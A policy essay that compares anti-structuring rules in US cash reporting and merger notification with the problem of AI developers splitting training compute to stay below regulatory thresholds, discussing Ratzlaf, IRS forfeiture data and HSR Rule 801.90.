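# Rules against splitting a limited activity into smaller pieces, and what they offer for limits on AI training compute

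## How splitting defeats a numerical limit, and how training compute is counted

Structuring is the division of one activity into smaller pieces so that each stays below the threshold at which a rule applies. The word comes from banking, where some customers break up large cash transactions to avoid a report to the government. Taxpayers, factory owners and companies that buy other companies can also split their activities in this way. So can AI developers, now that several governments regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Legislators respond with aggregation rules, which specify the pieces that an official must add together before comparing the total with the threshold.

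Any numerical limit gives people a reason to split an activity, because someone just above the number must file a report, seek a permit or stop, while someone doing almost the same thing just below it need do nothing. Legislators also like numbers for this sharp cutoff, which is easy to check and lets people know beforehand whether the rule applies to them. But if officials look at each act alone, a person can reach a large result through several small acts.

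A US federal employee with a government purchase card may buy ordinary supplies without the usual competition between suppliers, up to a "micro-purchase threshold". *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule in the Federal Register, raised that threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025. An office that needs $24,000 worth of desks could avoid the competition by placing two orders of $12,000, though the government would spend the same money on the same desks. *Split Purchases*, a section of the US Army's purchasing rules, forbids this and defines the offence as "the intentional breaking down of a known requirement".

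### Thresholds, caps and lawful planning

The purchase-card number is a threshold, a number above which a legal duty begins. Above it, the office may still buy its desks, but it must go through a contracting officer. A cap is a number above which the activity is forbidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements and draws the same distinction, calling the first a "regulated" threshold and the second a "strict" threshold. Four of the eight proposals give figures. Their caps run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute), and in three of the four, licensing or monitoring begins at a hundredth of the cap.

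Splitting does different harm under a threshold than under a cap. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A developer that splits its work to stay below a threshold avoids that scrutiny, though the work might have been lawful, while a developer that does so to stay below a cap ends up with what the law forbids. If an aggregation rule wrongly joins two unrelated projects, the developers lose some time on a report under a threshold, but they may lose the projects under a cap.

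Deliberately staying below a numerical limit is not in itself wrongdoing. In *Superior Oil v. Mississippi* (US Supreme Court, 1930), an oil company sold gasoline to seafood packers at the packers' wharves in Biloxi. The packers carried it by boat to Louisiana and supplied it to shrimp fishermen. Hoping to avoid Mississippi's gasoline tax, the company collected papers, signed by the boats' masters, that described each sale as a shipment to Louisiana. Justice Holmes wrote that the wish to avoid the tax was immaterial, because the meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. The company still lost, because the papers changed only how the sales were described, and the buyers had the gasoline in hand before it left Mississippi.

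A developer that faces a limit of 10^26 FLOP and therefore trains a smaller model with 9×10^25 FLOP has done what Holmes described. One that trains the larger model and merely records the work as several jobs looks more like the oil company. Holmes's reasoning does not settle the second case, because a statute may define the regulated activity as a single job, and each job would then be below the limit. Whether the division is lawful planning or prohibited avoidance depends on whether the legislator wrote an aggregation rule, and on its terms.

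### Four ways of adding the pieces together

Most aggregation rules use one of four tests, or a mixture of them. The Army's short text on split purchases has traces of all four.

Under an intent test, the regulator must prove why someone divided the activity. Since motives are hard to observe, the case depends largely on what the person knew. The Army's examples of forbidden splitting repeatedly include the condition that the buyer knew the total when making the first purchase. In a contrasting example, a cardholder places a $6,000 order on Monday, receives another request from the same customer on Wednesday, and orders $5,000 more from the same vendor. The two orders together exceed the old $10,000 threshold, but the cardholder did nothing wrong because they did not know about the second request on Monday.

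Under a relatedness test, the regulator must prove that the pieces depend on one another or serve one result, as when a cardholder buys similar items from several merchants. This avoids the difficulty of proving the buyer's motive but introduces the difficulty of defining "one result".

Under a common control test, the regulator adds together the acts of people or companies that the same owner or decision-maker directs, so it must prove who directs whom. The Army applies this idea when several cardholders under one supervisor buy similar items within a short time.

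The fourth answer is a counting window, a fixed period within which all pieces of a given kind are automatically added together. For example, an Army cardholder who saves up requests and buys once a day must treat all requests received that day as one requirement. The regulator needs to prove only the amounts, the dates and who acted. However, a window can include unrelated pieces and miss related ones that fall outside it. Legislators can reduce the first problem by excluding pieces below a minimum size.

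### Counting training compute

To apply any of these tests to AI, a regulator needs to know what to add up. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds data to the model and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. A training run is one continuous job of this kind. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

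FLOP measures the total number of operations, like the distance a car has travelled, while a chip's performance is a speed, measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

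For the commonest type of language model there is a simple estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which engineers cut text. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes. The computer first runs the model forward to obtain a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

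C = 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

The European Commission (2025) recommends the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Developers may instead calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average fraction of that peak achieved. In one of the guidelines' examples, 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100, at half of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, come to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30 per cent.

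Developers seldom train a model in a single run. They first pre-train it on broad data, which has traditionally taken most of the compute. They then fine-tune it on narrower data to improve it at particular tasks or change how it responds. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model.

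Synthetic data and distillation can also transfer abilities from one model to another, without transferring any weights. Synthetic data is training material that a model produced. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, often so that a small model learns to imitate a large one. In both cases the compute used to train the earlier model contributes to the later one, but the later model's 6ND does not include it. A model's "model lineage" is the set of earlier models whose weights or outputs went into making it, and existing laws differ on how much of that lineage they count.

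### One project in three pieces

A project of 1.2×10^26 FLOP exceeds a limit of 10^26 by a fifth if it is done as one run. By the formula, it could be the same 400-billion-parameter model trained on 50 trillion tokens. If the project is split into three pieces of 4×10^25 FLOP, with nearly 17 trillion tokens each, the register shows three entries, each at 40 per cent of the limit. Even with an error of 30 per cent, each piece would be far below the limit, so an official who checks the entries one at a time has no reason to investigate further.

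A developer can split training over time by using the weights from each run as the starting point for the next. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider this the most straightforward form of structuring because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the technical work.

A training run can also be split between organisations. Three organisations each hold a copy of the model, train it on their own share of the data, and combine their changes at intervals. This used to require extremely fast connections between the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer algorithms reduce the amount of data exchanged, often by a factor of up to 500, which potentially makes ordinary internet connections sufficient. By mid-2025, start-ups had pre-trained models of around 10 billion parameters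 using chips on different continents, far fewer than the 400 billion parameters in the example.

Kryś and colleagues also distinguish distributed training, in which one body coordinates all the sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply computing power without a central body coordinating them. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters for a common-control test because the test requires someone to be in control.

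Splitting training in either direction does not prove that a developer wants to avoid a rule. Developers routinely build on the weights of earlier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues expect this to become more common because it is hard to find enough electric power at a single site.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that one advantage of training compute as a regulatory measure is that it is hard to circumvent. For a given architecture and training algorithm, they argued, a developer cannot use less compute without getting a less capable model. A benchmark score is easier to game, since a developer might be able to change it without much changing what the model can do. They conceded that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they saw this as gradual progress in the field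 rather than evasion.

This is a good argument against a developer that shrinks its project. It has much less force against one that divides it. With the same model throughout, and the tokens in three batches,

6ND₁ + 6ND₂ + 6ND₃ = 6N(D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

and the total is still 1.2×10^26. The developer has given up no parameters, no data and no operations, so the link between compute and capability imposes no penalty. Only the figure on each entry has fallen.

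A developer who divides training into pieces that run simultaneously might end up with a worse model. The decentralised models that Kryś and colleagues examined did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though it is unclear how far that reflects the method's ultimate potential. Dividing the work this way would not save compute, because the new algorithms change how developers can use compute and do not imply that less of it is needed.

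Heim was aware of the problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Heim wrote with other co-authors, compares splitting training runs among data centres or cloud companies to structuring in money laundering. The two positions are compatible if the claim about circumvention concerns total compute and assumes that somebody adds it up. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly says that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and the models that developers can train below the threshold remain harmless. In the three-piece project, the last successive run uses only 4×10^25 FLOP, but the total compute used to train the resulting model is 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

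The definition of training compute can also hide the total. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning used so little compute and partly because developers would otherwise have to measure again after every minor change. Under that definition, a developer could call the first of its three runs pre-training and the other two fine-tuning. The official figure would stay at 4×10^25, although each round of "fine-tuning" used as much compute as the pre-training.

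## Cash deposits: the United States ban on structuring

Banking regulators faced the problem of splitting with cash long before AI regulators faced it with compute. US law uses two rules to deal with it. The first is a counting window, under which banks add up each customer's cash over one business day. The second is an intent test, under which it is a crime to divide cash to keep a bank from reporting it.

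### The daily count and the crime

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, when criminals were increasingly using banks to move money. Section 5313 of title 31 of the US Code and the Treasury's regulations require a bank to send the government a currency transaction report when it handles more than $10,000 in cash for a customer. They do not limit how much cash a customer may deposit. If someone deposits $50,000, the bank accepts the money and files the report.

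Another regulation, 31 CFR 1010.313, governs how banks add transactions together. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system, explains the rule in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). A bank must combine all the transactions that it knows are "by or on behalf of any person" in one business day, and file a report if either the cash coming in or the cash going out totals more than $10,000. Suppose a woman deposits $5,000 in cash into her own account and later that day deposits $6,000 in cash into her employer's. If the bank knows she made both deposits, it must report $11,000, whatever her reasons.

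Only the bank has to report the deposit. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) that the Treasury could have required customers to report as well but chose not to. The system therefore relies on an intermediary that sees the money arrive, a role that some proposals for AI would give to cloud providers.

For sixteen years, no federal statute expressly forbade customers to arrange their cash transactions to avoid the report. Prosecutors tried using a general law against concealing facts from federal agencies, but the appeals courts disagreed about whether it applied. One court upheld its use against a man who had bought about 21 cashier's checks (checks that a bank draws on its own funds) with about $185,000 in cash, some of them under false names. Other courts refused to convict, some because the law did not require customers to avoid splitting their transactions.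 According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a page from its manual for prosecutors, these rulings hampered cases against people who laundered drug money. Congress responded in 1986 by making structuring a specific offence.

*31 USC 5324*, a section of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to structure a transaction, or to help or attempt to do so, "for the purpose of evading" the report. The section also covers anyone who, for the same purpose, causes a bank to file no report or a false one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

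FinCEN's regulations define structuring very broadly. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), structuring can consist of one or more cash transactions, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. Because the definition sets no period for counting transactions and no minimum size, the crime differs from ordinary banking almost entirely in the customer's purpose. The total amount still matters, however. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the offence in 1986, it explained that a person who splits $2,000 into four parts of $500 would not be liable, because a single $2,000 transaction would not have required a report.

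Suppose a person splits $38,000 in cash into four deposits of $9,500. If the person makes all four at one bank on one day, the bank compares the total with the threshold and files a report. If the person makes one deposit a day for four days, the bank compares $9,500 with the threshold each time and files no report.

| How the cash goes in | What the daily count produces | Whether section 5324 applies |
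|---|---|---|
| Four deposits of $9,500 at one bank on one day | A report of $38,000, if the bank knows that one person made them | Yes, if the person was trying to evade the report, even though the attempt failed |
| Four deposits of $9,500 at four banks on one day | No report, because each bank sees only $9,500 | Yes, if the purpose was to evade the report |
| Four deposits of $9,500 at one bank on four days | No report, because each day's total is $9,500 | Yes, if the purpose was to evade the report |
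| A shop's takings of $9,500 a day, deposited daily for four days | No report | No, because the shop has no such purpose |

The last two rows describe the same deposits, so neither a bank clerk nor a tax investigator could tell the two cases apart using only the amounts and dates.

### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

On the evening of 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at the High Sierra, a casino in Reno, Nevada. He had a week to pay. On the due date he returned with $100,000 in cash and told the staff that he did not want a written report of the payment. An official explained that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without reporting anything. The casino then provided a limousine, and an employee to go with him to nearby banks.

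Ratzlaf learned that banks also had to report cash above $10,000, so he bought checks for $9,500, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife asked for two checks, one for each of them, but cancelled the purchase when the staff told them it would require a report. The daily count covered two purchases at the same bank but not purchases at different banks. Ratzlaf returned to the casino with $76,000 in checks, and a few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more.

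At Ratzlaf's trial for structuring, the judge told the jury that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and had tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him and sent him to prison. On appeal, Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports, and the government did not claim that the cash came from crime. The remaining dispute was whether a person could be guilty of structuring without knowing that it was illegal.

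The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four, holding that a person could not be convicted of structuring without knowing it was illegal. The justices disagreed over the word "willfully". Congress had put the ban in section 5324 but the penalty in section 5322, which punished only a person "willfully violating" the ban. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the ban already required a purpose to evade the report, so "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that. She wrote that judges should be slow to treat a word in a criminal statute as surplus. The same penalty section also covered other duties, such as declaring large sums of cash at the border. Appeals courts had read "willfully" in those cases to require a purpose to disobey the law, and Ginsburg saw no reason to give the word two meanings.

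The government replied that anyone who splits cash to defeat a report already has a bad purpose. Ginsburg disagreed, writing that structuring "is not inevitably nefarious". A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The government conceded at the hearing that it could prosecute her. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 decision about a two-cent stamp tax on checks of $20 or more, in which the Court had accepted that a debtor could write two checks for $10 and pay no tax. This is close to Holmes's view that people may go as near to a legal line as they can. Ginsburg added that Congress could say so if it wanted to punish people who did not know that structuring was a crime.

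Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, argued that ignorance of the law is generally no defence and that "willfully" usually means only that people know what they are doing. Ratzlaf knew about the reporting requirement and went from bank to bank to prevent a report. Blackmun doubted that the law would reach Ginsburg's business owner if she had legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits. He also rejected the comparison with tax. Legislators expect people to plan around the many thresholds in tax law, he said, so avoidance does not undermine the system, but evading a cash report deprives the government of the information the report exists to provide.

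That last argument is strong for any threshold meant to alert an official, including those for AI training. The debtor with two small checks costs the government two cents, but Ratzlaf's method left the Treasury unaware of a large movement of cash, which is what it had asked the banks to report. The argument explains why Congress might forbid splitting, and the majority did not dispute that Congress had done so, but it does not show that an ordinary customer would know about the ban.

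Blackmun also predicted that the ruling would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases", while the majority thought juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from their conduct. Both predictions had some merit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. People already convicted also began to file petitions.

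But some convictions survived, including the one upheld in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Dashney*. David Dashney had won about $92,400 at blackjack in Las Vegas, playing under another name. He went to Colorado and got a driving licence with his girlfriend's address, and on the same day the couple bought eleven cashier's checks from ten banks in and around Denver. He told one teller that the cash came from selling sunglasses. At another bank he fanned out ten checks for the teller to see, and he later argued that he would not have done this if he had known he was committing a crime. The judges thought a jury could see this openness as a "smokescreen". They held that efforts to conceal the structuring itself, beyond avoiding the report, tend to prove that a defendant knew it was illegal.

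### What prosecutors must prove since 1994

The Supreme Court ruled on 11 January 1994. Congress took up Ginsburg's invitation that year, and from 23 September section 5324 had its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Defendants can now be convicted even if they did not know that structuring was a crime.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, lists the three remaining elements of the offense in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The government must show that a person structured transactions, knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. It does not have to show that the money came from crime.

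Ratzlaf would have lost under the amended law, because casino and bank staff had told him about the report and he admitted he was trying to avoid it. Most investigators will not have such witnesses. If a shopkeeper has never discussed the matter with anyone, they may have little more than deposit slips, and must use the amounts on them as evidence not only that he made the deposits but also that he knew about the report and meant to avoid it.

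How strong the government's evidence must be depends on what it wants to do. To imprison someone, it must prove all three elements beyond reasonable doubt. It can also take the money through civil forfeiture, a procedure directed at the property itself that requires no conviction or criminal charge. To get a warrant to seize the money, the government needs only probable cause. To keep the money after a contested case, it must show that a violation is more likely than not.

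### Businesses with the same owner

A person could also divide cash among companies. The daily total then depends on whether the bank treats the companies as one person. In its 2012 guidance, FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons, even if they have the same owner, so a bank should not automatically add their transactions together.

The bank can set that presumption aside if the businesses do not operate independently. FinCEN's examples are businesses that have the same employees and address, a business that repeatedly pays another's expenses from its account, and an owner who repeatedly pays personal bills from business accounts. There are "no universal rules", and the bank decides from what it learns in the ordinary course of its work. Once it concludes that the businesses are not independent, it must combine their transactions from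 then on.

In one of the worked examples, Company A and Company B have the same owner, operate from the same address and continually mix their funds. An employee of A deposits $6,000, and on the same day an employee of B deposits $5,000. The bank should report $11,000 and name both companies. If the two companies kept separate premises, staff and books, the bank would not report the same deposits.

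The presumption spares an investor who owns a laundry and an unrelated restaurant from reports that combine the two. It also means that someone who owns three properly separate companies could have each of them deposit $9,500 on the same day, and no bank would have to add the deposits up to $28,500. If the owner chose those amounts to evade a report, section 5324 would still apply, because the definition of structuring covers acting with other persons or on their behalf. But the authorities would have to prove the owner's purpose.

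### Lawful money caught by the ban

After 2005 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, increasingly used civil forfeiture against suspected structuring. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture and represents people who have lost money to it, obtained the agency's data through a freedom-of-information request. In *Seize First, Question Later*, Carpenter and Salzman (2015) counted 2,501 seizures from 2005 to 2012, worth $242.6 million. The annual number rose from 114 to 639. Half of the seizures were for less than about $34,000, and 86 per cent were civil.

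In more than a third of the seizures, the agency used the civil procedure and suspected only structuring. The government seized but never forfeited nearly half of the money. When it did forfeit money, the process took almost a year on average.

One of the firm's clients, Terry Dehko, ran a supermarket in Fraser, Michigan. The IRS took $35,651 from the store's account because of a series of deposits under $10,000. The store's insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so the family took money to the bank before it reached that amount. The IRS took $32,821 for the same reason from Carole Hinders, who owned a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, and agreed to return it only after more than a year and a half. Neither owner faced a criminal charge.

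The Hirsch brothers, who supplied sweets and snacks to convenience stores on Long Island, are harder to classify. They kept their deposits below $10,000 on their accountant's advice, and the IRS seized more than $446,000 from them. In *IRS Seizure of Assets Using Anti-Structuring Laws*, a post on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, their lawyer argued that they lacked the intent the law requires. A customer who deliberately stays below a figure may well be trying to evade the report, but may instead be following an accountant's advice, so an investigator would have to ask about the reason.

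These clients came from an advocacy firm, and the IRS data recorded what agents suspected rather than what owners had done. The inspector general's review is better evidence because its auditors drew a random sample and read the case files. They selected 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets by the civil procedure, mainly for structuring, and dropped five that did not fit. In 23 of the remaining 301, they could not determine where the money came from. Of the other 278, they found an illegal source or some other illegal activity in 26 and classified 252, or 91 per cent, as involving money from legal sources.

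The IRS found tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government took and kept $17.1 million without evidence that the owners had hidden criminal income or underreported their earnings. Together with the 26 cases involving illegal activity, the tax cases make up 47 of 278, or about one in six. According to IRS data for 2005 to 2012, the agency suspected the owner of hiding some other crime in over half of its civil seizures. The periods and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that agents often failed to substantiate such suspicions.

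Owners counted in the 91 per cent may still have been guilty of structuring, because section 5324 applies even to honestly earned money. The auditors thought that the pattern of deposits in many of these cases was compelling and might indicate tax avoidance. They also looked only at civil seizures, so the figure does not describe structuring prosecutions in general. The review does establish that the agency seldom found out what owners intended before seizing their money. It relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to justify a seizure and usually interviewed the owner afterwards, often on the same day. In 54 investigations the owner offered a realistic defence or explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that the agency had considered it.

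The courts did little to correct this. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case until a judge decided it. She won because the government had filed its complaint too late, so the judge did not examine her intent.

Some of the blame belongs to civil forfeiture rather than the intent test. Agents could seize money first on probable cause, owners had to fight to recover money they needed to pay suppliers, and state and local police who took part could receive up to 80 per cent of the proceeds. If prosecutors had needed to convince a jury of each owner's purpose, they would probably have brought far fewer cases. But they would also have spent much more on each one, since the agency's "quick hit" seizures avoided the slow work of proving intent.

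In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015, although it had been falling before the change. The IRS continued to pursue David and Larry Vocatura despite the policy. In May 2016 the Vocaturas, represented by the Institute for Justice, were still demanding the return of more than $68,000.

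Congress wrote the policy into statute in 2019 so that the IRS could not reverse it on its own. According to the Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes*, structuring accounted for more than a quarter of the agency's seizures in 2012 and half a per cent in 2019. The IRS also returned over $9.9 million to 174 owners. The reform restricts what the IRS may seize but does not change the offence, so a shopkeeper who splits honest takings to evade the report is still committing a crime.

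### The $10,000 figure and suspicious patterns

Inflation affects how many people come near the threshold. When the government first set it, $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has urged regulators to adjust the figure. In September 2026 the general threshold was still $10,000, but the Treasury was considering an increase. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might also take into account how long a bank had known a customer.

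Near the Mexican border, the government has instead lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a requirement for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. Avoiding a report on the same sum now takes about ten times as many pieces, but the businesses must also report many more ordinary customers.

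Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions of at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a customer designed them to evade a currency report. These reports can alert investigators to deposits spread over several days, which the daily count misses. The requirement also gives a cautious bank a reason to report anyone whose deposits are close to $10,000.

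In October 2025 FinCEN, the Federal Reserve and three other federal regulators told banks that transactions at or near $10,000 do not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has some further reason to suspect evasion. Banks also do not have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN did not change the underlying rules, and it still expects banks to design their programmes to detect structuring. It said the aim was to stop banks from spending resources on reports that do not help investigators.

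Splitting deposits is illegal only if the customer does it to evade the reporting requirement, and the IRS often failed to check for that purpose when it seized accounts. Four deposits of $9,500 on four days may be an attempt to hide $38,000 or the takings of a busy shop. A rule that added up each customer's deposits over a week would cover both. The honest shop would suffer only a form that its bank had to file, but a determined customer could avoid the rule by spreading the deposits over a longer period. The intent test has no time limit, so it can cover a customer who waits a month, provided that someone can prove why he waited. When IRS agents guessed at intent instead, shopkeepers lost the money in their accounts.

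## Merger notification: adding up related purchases

A company can also buy a competitor in pieces. It can buy shares in small lots, have several subsidiaries each buy some, or ask a bank to hold part of the stake for a while. US regulators handle the first two methods with fixed rules that add up what the buyer and all the companies it controls hold in the target. Regulators use an intent test for schemes that those rules miss.

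### Advance notice of large deals

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, the parties to a large acquisition must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (1978), which contains the first detailed rules, explains that the Act gave the agencies notice of a deal and a chance to ask a court to stop it in time, but did not change which mergers are legal. The agencies can still challenge a completed merger, but the law firm HSF Kramer, in an analysis of the Act's anti-avoidance rule, compares that to trying to "unscramble the eggs".

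In 2026 the duty begins when a deal will leave the buyer holding more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares or assets. The figure was $126.4 million in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Raises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026). The rules express the threshold as "$50 million (as adjusted)", and the FTC updates the amount each year.

For deals worth up to about $535.5 million, the parties must also meet a "size of person" test. One side needs annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million, and the other at least $26.8 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 Revised Thresholds and Filing Fees for HSR Filings*. The test does not apply to larger deals.

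### Finding the buyer and adding up its holdings

To apply these figures, the parties have to identify the buyer. They follow the chain of control upward from the company that signs the contract until they reach a company or individual that nobody else controls, which the FTC calls the "ultimate parent entity". The ultimate parent and everything it controls, directly or through other companies, make up one "person", whose holdings all count towards a single total.

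A company controls another if it holds at least half of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership or another body without voting shares if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the body closes. Two parents that each own half of a company therefore both control it, and each must count all of that company's holdings.

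The rules do not dilute control as it passes down a chain of entities. In one of the FTC's examples, A has a right to half the profits of each of two partnerships, B and C. B and C form another partnership, E, with an outsider, and each of the three takes a third of the profits. A will end up with only a third of E's profits, but the rules credit A with the full two thirds that goes to B and C, so A controls E.

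A foreign state is not an "entity" under the definitions, so two companies it controls are separate persons, and neither has to count the other's purchases.

Under the rule in LegalFix's *§ 801.13*, a buyer must count all the voting shares it will hold in the target after the purchase, including those it bought earlier. It values its existing shares in a listed company at the market price, not at what it paid for them.

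Suppose Alder owns 60 per cent of Birch, 50 per cent of Cedar and 30 per cent of Dogwood. All three own shares in a listed company called Elm. Birch paid $40 million for its Elm shares, which are now worth $70 million. Cedar's are worth $30 million and Dogwood's $50 million. Alder wants to buy Elm shares worth another $35 million. Its total is:

$70 million + $30 million + $35 million = $135 million

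Alder must notify the agencies before it buys, provided that the parties are large enough and no exemption applies. All of Birch's holding counts, even though Alder owns only 60 per cent of Birch. Dogwood's $50 million does not count, because Alder does not control Dogwood. The agencies do not need to know why Birch and Cedar bought their shares, or whether they consulted each other.

The sum also includes all the shares the buyer still holds, no matter when it bought them. Birch could have bought its shares ten years ago, in a purchase too small to report, and they would still count today. Banks, by contrast, total a customer's cash separately for each day.

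A buyer that agrees to buy assets, such as factories or patents, from a company must also count any others that it bought, or agreed to buy, from the same company in the previous 180 days. It can leave out assets that it has since sold, and those whose purchase was already subject to the Act. In 2026, a buyer that agreed to two purchases of $80 million each, 90 days apart, would have to report a total of $160 million. If it waited 200 days between them, the ordinary counting rule would not require a report.

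The order of purchases can also matter, as an overview by the FTC makes clear:

| What the buyer already holds | What it buys next from the same company | Does it add the two together? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | More shares | Yes, however old the first purchase |
| Shares | Assets | Yes, unless it reported the share purchase or a particular exemption covered it |
| Assets | More assets | Yes, within 180 days and if the first purchase was not subject to the Act |
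| Assets | Shares | No |

A buyer that acquires $80 million of shares and then $80 million of assets has to file. If it buys the assets first, the counting rules do not require a filing, even though it ends up with the same property.

### Rule 801.90

The FTC anticipated that companies would use such gaps. One of the official examples in LegalFix's *§ 801.90* concerns a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company. The owner agrees to sell the whole chain for more than $50 million, the threshold in the example. Instead of filing, the buyer and seller sign five contracts, each covering four stores for $12 million, and complete one a day for five days.

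The ordinary rules do not add the contracts together, because they count the buyer's existing holdings only in companies that still belong to the seller. After the first day, four of the stores belong to the buyer, so they do not count toward the next day's purchase. The buyer acquires $60 million of stores through five sales of $12 million each, none of which is reported.

Under Rule 801.90, the agencies must disregard any transaction or device "employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the Act to the substance of what happened. They therefore treat the five contracts as one sale, which the parties should have reported.

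Under the ban on structuring cash, splitting a transaction is a crime if the purpose is evasion. Under Rule 801.90, that purpose only allows the agencies to look past the form of a deal, and they must then show that the parties had to report the underlying deal. FTC staff explained in 2019 that a buyer that acquires shares worth less than the threshold breaks no rule, even if it chose the amount to avoid a review, because the purchase is the same in substance as in form.

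The staff decide whether parties had the forbidden purpose by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Two companies that choose a structure because it lowers their taxes have not used an avoidance device, even if they file later as a result. But a good business reason does not protect companies that could get what they wanted only by not filing on time.

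In 2020 the FTC's staff restated the test as whether the parties would have chosen this form but for the duty to file and wait. The staff treated the two versions as equivalent, but parties with mixed motives could pass one and fail the other. Suppose a structure saves tax and also brings payment forward by two months, and either benefit alone would have persuaded the parties. They pass the "but for" test because they would have chosen the structure for the tax saving even if no filing duty existed. They could still fail the other version because one of the benefits that motivated them came from delay.

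On the same occasion the staff withdrew a fixed exception. A company about to be sold can pay its owners a large special dividend, which may shrink it enough that it no longer meets the size-of-person test. In 2003 the staff had advised that such a dividend could never be an avoidance device. They now consider each dividend's circumstances, and decline to tell companies in advance whether Rule 801.90 applies to a particular plan. This makes the rule harder to plan around, but leaves honest companies less certain whether it applies to them.

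### Investment banks and a partnership without a parent

In the 1980s the threshold was only $15 million, which was inconveniently low for an investor secretly building a stake in a large listed company. In a company worth $2 billion, $15 million buys less than 1 per cent of the shares, while securities law required public disclosure only above 5 per cent. An investor who filed under the HSR Act also had to inform the target, which could then prepare a defence.

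Some investors therefore brought in an investment bank. According to HSF Kramer, the bank bought shares in the same target, so that it and the investor together held more than the threshold. They were separate "persons", so the ordinary rules did not add their shares together. But they had also signed a put-call agreement. After a certain time, the bank could require the investor to buy its shares (the put), or the investor could require the bank to sell them (the call).

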